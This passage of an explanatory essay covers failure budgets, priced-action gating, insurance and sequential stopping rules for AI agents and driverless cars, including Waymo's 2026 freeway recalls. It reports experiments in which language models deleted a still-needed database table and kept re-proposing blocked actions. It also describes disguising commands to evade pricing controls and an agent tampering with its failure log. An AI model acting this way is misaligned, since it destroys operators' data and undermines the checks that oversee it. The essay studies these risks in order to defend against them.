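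2. It sets the money aside. If the price fits within the remaining budget, the program deducts it and issues a permission for that action alone. Otherwise, it carries out the safe default or asks a human.
3. It carries out the action. The program first checks that the relevant data and the contract have not changed since the quote. If they have, it must quote again or use the safe default.

The budget falls by the full price even if the action does no harm. If the budget is 1,000 and an action priced at 300 causes a loss of 20, the agent has 700 left, not 980. This caution supports a guarantee for the whole run. With probability at least 1 − α, total losses never exceed the total set aside, counting only losses beyond what the safe defaults would have caused. The proof is short:

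1. Let α_s be the largest allowed probability that action s costs more than its price, given everything that has happened before.
2. Choose these allowances so that they add up to at most α over T actions. This is the spending schedule. Chen gives each action an equal share, α/T, but an operator could allot more to early or late actions.
3. Total losses can exceed the total set aside only if at least one action costs more than its price. The probability of that is at most the sum of the allowances, α.

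The program never sets aside more than the budget, so losses stay within the budget with the same probability. As with the sum of the hazards, this holds even if the losses are not independent.

The first step is the hardest to satisfy. With a tolerance of 0.5% and 1,000 actions, each price has to be high enough with probability 99.9995%. Chen's margin for error can come from conformal prediction, a method that ranks the errors of earlier estimates and uses one of the largest as the margin. At this level, the method needs about 200,000 comparable past cases. An operator with fewer cases has to make an assumption about the tail of the losses, and that assumption may be wrong. Chen does not directly test whether the prices meet the condition, and leaves that to later work.

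### The reserve for half of an agent's authority

Chen then measured how much capital the program needs before it lets an agent use half of its authority. In the simplest case, this means carrying out half of the actions that have a price. In the refund, retail and airline environments, more powerful actions count more.

| Environment | Source of the actions | Reserve for 50% of authority | Reserve for 75% |
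|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Simulator with five scenarios | 289 | 651 |
| Retail service | 30 published runs by GPT-4o | 576 | 876 |
| Airline service | 30 published runs by GPT-4o | 1,014 | 2,150 |
| Database work | 360 recorded runs by three models | 6,457 | Not reached |

The reserve for half of the authority varies 22-fold. Chen attributes the order to how hard the worst actions are to reverse. The contract caps refunds, but an airline booking involves a third party, and a deleted database table can't be recovered without a backup. One passage in the paper puts the database figure above 8,000, but the paper also reports that agents had used more than half of their authority by then, which supports 6,457.

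In the database results, raising the budget by 4% removed most of the protection. With a budget of 6,250, the average loss was $227 and no agent carried out a destructive action. With 6,500, 53% of runs included a destructive action and the average loss rose to $947, nearly 90% of the loss without any controls. An operator might raise the budget to let the agent finish more work, but should first check which additional actions the larger budget would allow.

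Chen assigned losses to the database actions with a preset model and to refunds with a simulator, which also counted a loss for wrongly refusing a legitimate customer. The retail and airline losses are proxies based on the reserves themselves. None of these figures come from insurance claims. They are useful for comparing budgets within one environment, but a company could not use them to set its own capital.

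Chen also ran a live test in which GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed actions on a real database. One task was to remove a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to delete old rows. With a budget of 500, the program prevented the loss in all 30 runs. This confirms that the gate works but is little evidence that the prices are right, because the harmful actions were priced at more than ten times the whole budget.

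With a budget of 6,500, the program allowed the models to delete the table. Both GPT models deleted it in all five runs, while DeepSeek deleted it in two and never proposed it in the other three. After the first refusal, the models made between 1.0 and 2.4 further priced proposals on average. GPT-5.4 mini was the most persistent on the first task and the least persistent on the second, so a model's behaviour on one task may be a poor guide to the capital it needs on another.

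### Pricing tasks and shared faults

An insurer may prefer to charge for a whole task. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, calculate a premium from the customer, the task and the trace, which is the record of what the agent did. The same edit to a file may be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. Their premium is

Premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

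Here θ is an ordinary margin for profit and costs. The second term, called tail loading, pays for the capital the insurer needs in bad years.

In a simulated portfolio, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 for charging every customer of a product the same amount. Part of this advantage comes from the simulation's design, because the rules that produce the "true" losses also use the trace. In an expert review, 295 of 300 labels were accepted unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the size of the losses, which they based on scenarios and public incidents.

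An insurer that priced risk accurately but added no tail loading was solvent, meaning its premiums covered claims and administrative costs, in only 4.5% of simulated periods. With a loading of λ = 1, this rose to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. Pricing alone did not reduce the worst losses. On 1,000 real coding traces, those losses fell by 72% when the system also used the pricing information to stop or review risky actions before they happened. It reviewed 18.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave similar protection.

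As with the robot fleet, adding customers does not average out losses from a fault in a model they all use. Suppose such a fault has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and the average loss per customer is 100 in a year with the fault and 1 in a year without it. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the standard deviation of the average loss approaches 9.9 as the number of customers grows. The insurer therefore has to limit its cover, buy reinsurance or rely on a public backstop.

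An insurer with several lines of business needs to estimate how likely they are to fail together. Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2026), in *Multivariate Ruin in Lévy-Driven Insurance Risk Models Under Heavy Tails*, show that standard theory can put this probability at zero in the limit, which doesn't help the insurer set capital. If two lines are independent and a tenfold increase in capital makes each one's failure 100 times less likely, their joint failure becomes 10,000 times less likely. If a single event can hit both lines, the improvement may be much smaller.

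### Operators who game the contract

A company that pays for each risky action has an incentive to make its actions look less risky. In Chen's stress tests, a $500 refund required a reserve of 675, but an early version of the contract required no reserve for ten $50 coupons. The revised contract adds the coupons together, requires the same 675, and approves or refuses the whole group before any coupon goes out. Disguising a command to delete a table as a general database request cut its reserve from 1,000 to 230 until the program began to read the command itself.

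In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) considers five ways to game a contract. An operator can split an action, spread it across several accounts, choose the safe default after seeing the price, produce requests that the program cannot read, or run a less reliable model than the one it declared.

Unreadable requests are a problem because a simple contract would count them as safe. In one of Chen's experiments, about 36% of requests from the model Kimi-K2.5 were invalid. Suppose the operator pays 10 in charges for a valid action worth 6, but loses 2 through delays when a request fails. It then loses 4 on a valid action and only 2 on a failed request, so it does better with an unreliable model. A fee for each failed request removes this incentive if it is at least as high as the average charge the operator avoids when a request fails. The earlier contract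 similarly prices an unreadable request as the most expensive of up to five plausible interpretations.

To add up split actions, the insurer must know which accounts the same company controls. For false declarations, Chen proposes a penalty schedule under which declaring the true model is never worse than lying. These rules remove the profit from manipulation, but as Chen notes, they do not make the agent safe.

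### The market in 2026

Insurers already cover much of the damage that AI agents may do, often without having priced the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026 was "silent", meaning it came from cyber, liability and other policies that do not mention AI. Insurers have begun to add exclusions, and US regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusion forms submitted to them. A company that relies on an existing policy to cover its agents should therefore check the policy at each renewal.

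Specialist policies for AI failures have limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues expect cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. That forecast may be optimistic, and the lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance.

They also recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying AI model, because three providers supply over 80% of the enterprise market. This protects the insurer from a shared fault, but leaves its customers uninsured against one of the risks they can least control. If the delivery company buys such a policy, it still needs its own capital to cover losses from a faulty model update, and detailed logs to prove that the model didn't cause any other loss.

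### Losses beyond a firm's assets

A company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million, but the firm's expected loss is only $10,000. The firm has little financial reason to spend $100,000 on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though it would prevent ten times that much expected damage. Limited liability can lead the firm to take risks, just as it can lead an agent with a small budget to take them.

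Mandatory insurance would make the firm pay for more of the risk. If the law required $1 billion of cover, the premium would be at least about $1 million, and an insurer might reduce it for a firm that installed the safeguard. Governments took this approach to workplace injuries in the early 1900s. It works only if insurers can offer enough cover and tell a careful firm from a careless one. With cover limited to $50 million today, the requirement would amount to a ban on the agent, which may be right for some uses.

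For larger losses, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, which would give each developer a reason to watch the others. They also discuss a government backstop modelled on the one for US nuclear power, where private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility beyond that.

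The objection to a backstop is that it can encourage carelessness. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this happened with the US terrorism insurance programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy. They reply that a government will probably have to help after a disaster anyway, so it should collect premiums and impose safety requirements beforehand. This argument is persuasive only if the government can enforce the requirements on companies it would be reluctant to shut down.

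Another proposal, from co-author Gabriel Weil, is to charge firms for near misses through larger punitive damages. If an incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage was $1 billion, and a court could make the firm pay while it still exists. Other scholars want to limit punitive damages because these damages make liability harder to insure.

### Harms that no reserve covers

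If the delivery robot permanently injures a pedestrian, the company owes compensation and should have the capital or insurance to pay it, but having that money does not raise the limit of five failures. The same applies to Chen's reserve. A rich enough operator could afford any action that has a price, so the program has to refuse potentially terminal actions regardless of the budget.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes costing more than about $50 billion. The COVID-19 pandemic caused over $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States, 200 times as much. A government can raise that much by borrowing and taxing, but it cannot restore the lives lost.

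Even a government's money is useful only if someone can supply what it needs to buy. After a local disaster, builders and doctors can come from elsewhere. If a harm permanently damages all of society, no unaffected economy can supply them, and after human extinction nobody would be left to make or receive payments.

Insurers can still make such harms less likely through the conditions they set. From the 1980s, US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists studied past claims to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less in premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues report that the programme was widely seen as a major cause. But the insurers learned from deaths and injuries that had already happened. For a harm that society could not survive, insurers would have to base their conditions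 on near misses and tests.

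## Monitoring the budget and deciding when to stop

A limit of five failures protects people only if someone counts the failures and can stop the robot. The company can also use the count to check whether the robot is as safe as expected. Suppose the company planned a ten-month trial because it expected at most 0.5 failures a month, or five in total. If the robot fails three times in the first two months, the company has to judge whether its estimate was too low or the extra failures were bad luck.

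### Checking a failure rate repeatedly

Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at the data. If the company tests each month's failures separately, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Testing the running total every month lowers this chance because successive totals share most of their data, but it still approaches 100% if the checks never end.

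A likelihood ratio solves this problem. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, here the tolerated rate of 0.5 failures a month and an alternative of 1 a month. After n failures in t months,

Likelihood ratio = 2^n × e^(−0.5t)

The ratio starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, and each month without a failure cuts it by 39%. If the true failure rate equals the tolerated rate, these effects cancel on average, so the ratio is a martingale, like the danger score behind Lundberg's inequality. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) gives a short general proof. Statisticians call a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 a test martingale.

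In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville showed that a test martingale has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains this with fair bets. A gambler has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling their money. By the same rule, the chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most 5%. The company can therefore check the ratio as often as it likes and raise the alarm when it reaches 20. The proof works like that of Lundberg's inequality.

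| Months | Average failures at the tolerated rate | Failures needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 | 19 |

A single test at the end of month ten would need ten failures to raise the alarm, two fewer than monitoring that lets the company check at any time. The alarm is slightly too cautious because the last failure usually pushes the ratio above 20 rather than exactly to 20, so the true chance of a false alarm here is about 4%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold to correct for this, and how to lower it further if the monitoring has a fixed end date. Without an end date, the company could lower its threshold from 20 to about 16, but the alarm at ten months would still need 12 failures.

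### Why the count has to trigger the stop

Twelve failures are more than twice the budget. Even a robot that fails at double the tolerated rate averages only ten in that time. The alarm for such a robot comes after about 17 months and 17 failures on average. With q = 1/1,000, those 17 failures carry a 1.7% risk of terminal harm, more than three times the 0.5% tolerance.

Accepting more false alarms does not help enough, because even with a false-alarm rate of 50%, it would still take nine failures to trigger the alarm at ten months. The test starts from the assumption that the robot meets its target, and that assumption stands until the data show otherwise. This protects the company from stopping a good robot.

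That presumption is reasonable for the repair fund. If losses double from one a month to two, the same kind of alarm takes about eight months on average to go off, while a fund of 25.4 average losses lasts about 34 months. For terminal harm, the robot has to stop at the fifth failure, even without convincing statistical evidence that it is missing its target. A robot that exactly meets its target has a 56% chance of reaching that limit within ten months, so reaching it shows that the robot has used up the risk the company accepted but doesn't prove that the robot is worse than its target.

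The company can get earlier warning from precursors, which are events that tend to come before failures. Suppose the robot brakes hard for pedestrians 50 times for every failure. If both rates double, a test on the braking events detects the change in about ten days, before most robots would have failed once. However, a robot that stops recognising pedestrians will brake less often while becoming more dangerous, so the company should also investigate a sudden fall in precursors and record some of them with equipment that doesn't depend on the robot's perception.

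### Limits on each action

The company can also refuse actions that are too risky. If it divides its 0.5% tolerance equally among a million actions, each may carry at most a 5 in a billion chance of terminal harm. Equal shares waste some of the tolerance on harmless actions. If only 1,000 of the million could hurt anyone, each of those could have a limit of 5 in a million.

Nobody can confirm a limit of 5 in a billion by trial, since that would take about 600 million actions without terminal harm. The estimate has to come from a model of the world, which may be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to allow for this. If one of several theories is correct but nobody knows which, the safe choice is to act on the highest estimate of harm from any plausible theory.

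Their guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action, works as follows:

1. Give every theory a starting probability, and update these probabilities as data arrive.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep each theory that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. Calculate the action's chance of harm under each remaining theory, and take the highest.
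4. Reject the action if this figure exceeds a limit C.

Let w be the starting probability of the true theory. If α is smaller than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the figure in step 3 is never below the true chance of harm. The proof again uses Ville's inequality. Let p be the true theory's current probability. On average 1/p does not rise, so the chance that p ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. The true theory therefore stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ.

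For the robot, the company could allot 0.1% to δ and divide the other 0.4% among a million actions, which gives C = 4 in a billion. If w is 1/1,000, α must be below one in a million, so theories that the data have made very improbable can still block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bandit with ten options, in which a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward, and it rejected few actions when α was near 1, so the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that averaged the theories' estimates.

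Like Kosoy's, this guarantee fails if the true theory is missing from the list, and more computing power cannot add it. A learned system can also only approximate the probabilities, and the agent might find actions whose danger the estimator misses. Bengio and colleagues list both approximation error and excessive caution as open problems. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* argues that this kind of safety could improve with more computing power, because the estimates would improve.

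Another difficulty is that an agent with access to its own failure log could tamper with it. Until someone tampers with the records, a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only recorded harm make the same predictions. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories, and it can reject a first act of tampering if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

### Stopping rules in medicine and software

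Clinical researchers have long used small failure budgets. In the "3+3" design, common in early cancer trials, doctors give a dose to three patients. If none has a severe side effect, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose can rise only if none of them has one. A second case at any point rules out that dose and all higher ones.

The rule stops the trial quickly and limits how many patients are harmed at each dose, but with so few patients, passing it is weak evidence that a dose is safe. If a dose severely harms half of those who take it, the trial still has a 17% chance of moving on to a higher one.

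Larger trials often have an independent committee that sees the results for each treatment group while the trial is running. The sponsor usually does not see them, so its hopes for the drug cannot influence the interpretation of a worrying trend. The statistical plan divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the committee's reviews of the data. Many trials also require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop early for benefit. A company with a failure budget could adopt both the independent committee and the lower threshold for stopping for harm.

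Software companies use error budgets, a practice that Google's engineers popularised. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the budget is 0.1%, or about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. While budget remains, developers may release new features. Once it runs out, they typically pause releases and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

| | 3+3 drug trial | Software error budget |
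|---|---|---|
| What counts | Patients with severe side effects | Minutes of downtime or failed requests |
| Typical limit | Fewer than two in up to six patients | 0.1% of the period |
| At the limit | Nobody else gets that dose or a higher one | New features wait, but the service keeps running |
| Refill | None at that dose | Continuous or monthly |

Error budgets are designed for recoverable outages. The budget refills because last month's downtime does no further damage once the service is back, and an unspent budget is a reason to take more risks. Both features would be dangerous in a budget for terminal harm, and such a budget should never refill.

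### Waymo's record and its freeway failures

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had an excellent crash record in 2026 but also failed repeatedly in ways that the record did not measure. By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports a similar result from an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

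Waymo's comparison uses surface streets only, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles, and it has too little data to assess deaths separately. It counts only crashes, so it omits a car that speeds through a closed lane without hitting anything. It also combines many versions of the software. If a new version doubled the injury-crash rate for ten million miles, it would cause about seven extra crashes and lower the 82% figure by less than one percentage point.

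Waymo described the freeway failures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. On April 11 and 19, Waymo recorded six events in Phoenix in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing them on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again. Waymo decided on a recall in June, and began updating the software on June 16 and resuming freeway driving on June 25.

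The failures returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a recall notice listing at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo updated its software again. Wilkins reports that three more cars entered a closed section a few days after the update. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates a three-car entry near Burlingame to November 5. If both articles describe the same event, the discrepancy in dates matters, because an entry after the update would show that the update had not fixed the problem. On November 6, another car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

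On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, although the order applied only in California. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company also filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals.

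A fleet-wide budget of five closed-lane entries would have run out on April 19. Waymo's committee acted soon afterwards, so the internal stop in the spring came at about the right time. But the company allowed driverless freeway rides again before May 18, and the seven entries that day show how quickly a shared fault can exceed a small budget. In the autumn, Waymo responded to at least eight incidents with a software update, and the nationwide pause came only after the regulator had acted. A limit set in advance would have made the stop depend less on the company's judgement of its latest fix.

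The DMV's order was suitably narrow. It stopped driverless rides on freeways, which Waymo's good safety record on surface streets did not cover, and let the surface-street rides continue. By Waymo's figures, switching riders from its cars to average human drivers on surface streets leads to about three more injury crashes per million miles, so a ban on all driverless rides could have caused more injuries than it prevented.

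### What a resumption rule would need

Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. To turn "reliably" into a rule that anyone can check, the regulator would need to specify several things:

1. **The unit.** Count closed-lane entries per construction zone encountered, because cars can drive many freeway miles without meeting one.
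2. **The evidence.** Set a maximum failure rate and a level of confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that cars enter fewer than one closed zone in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can intervene before an entry becomes a crash.
3. **The software version.** Restart the count after any update that could affect the result, unless the company can show that the earlier evidence still applies.
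4. **The scale.** Begin with a few cars in one area, so that a shared fault cannot cause seven entries in a day.
5. **The next stop.** Fix the number of entries that will end the service again, and name someone outside the operating team who can enforce it.

An earlier Waymo recall shows why a software update is weak evidence that a problem is fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for school buses but drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arms were still out. Waymo said it had fully deployed a fix by November 17, 2025. Almost a year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The raw count does not prove that the fix failed, since the cars may have met many more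 buses afterwards. The rate of incidents per encounter would show whether the cars had improved.

A successful fix also does not restore the part of the budget that earlier failures used up. If the delivery company allows its robot five more failures after each of four fixes, the total allowed rises from five to 25. Unless the fixes also make each failure less likely to be terminal, the risk over the whole programme is about 2.5%, five times what the company originally accepted. The people exposed to that risk should decide whether to accept the increase before the robot returns to service.
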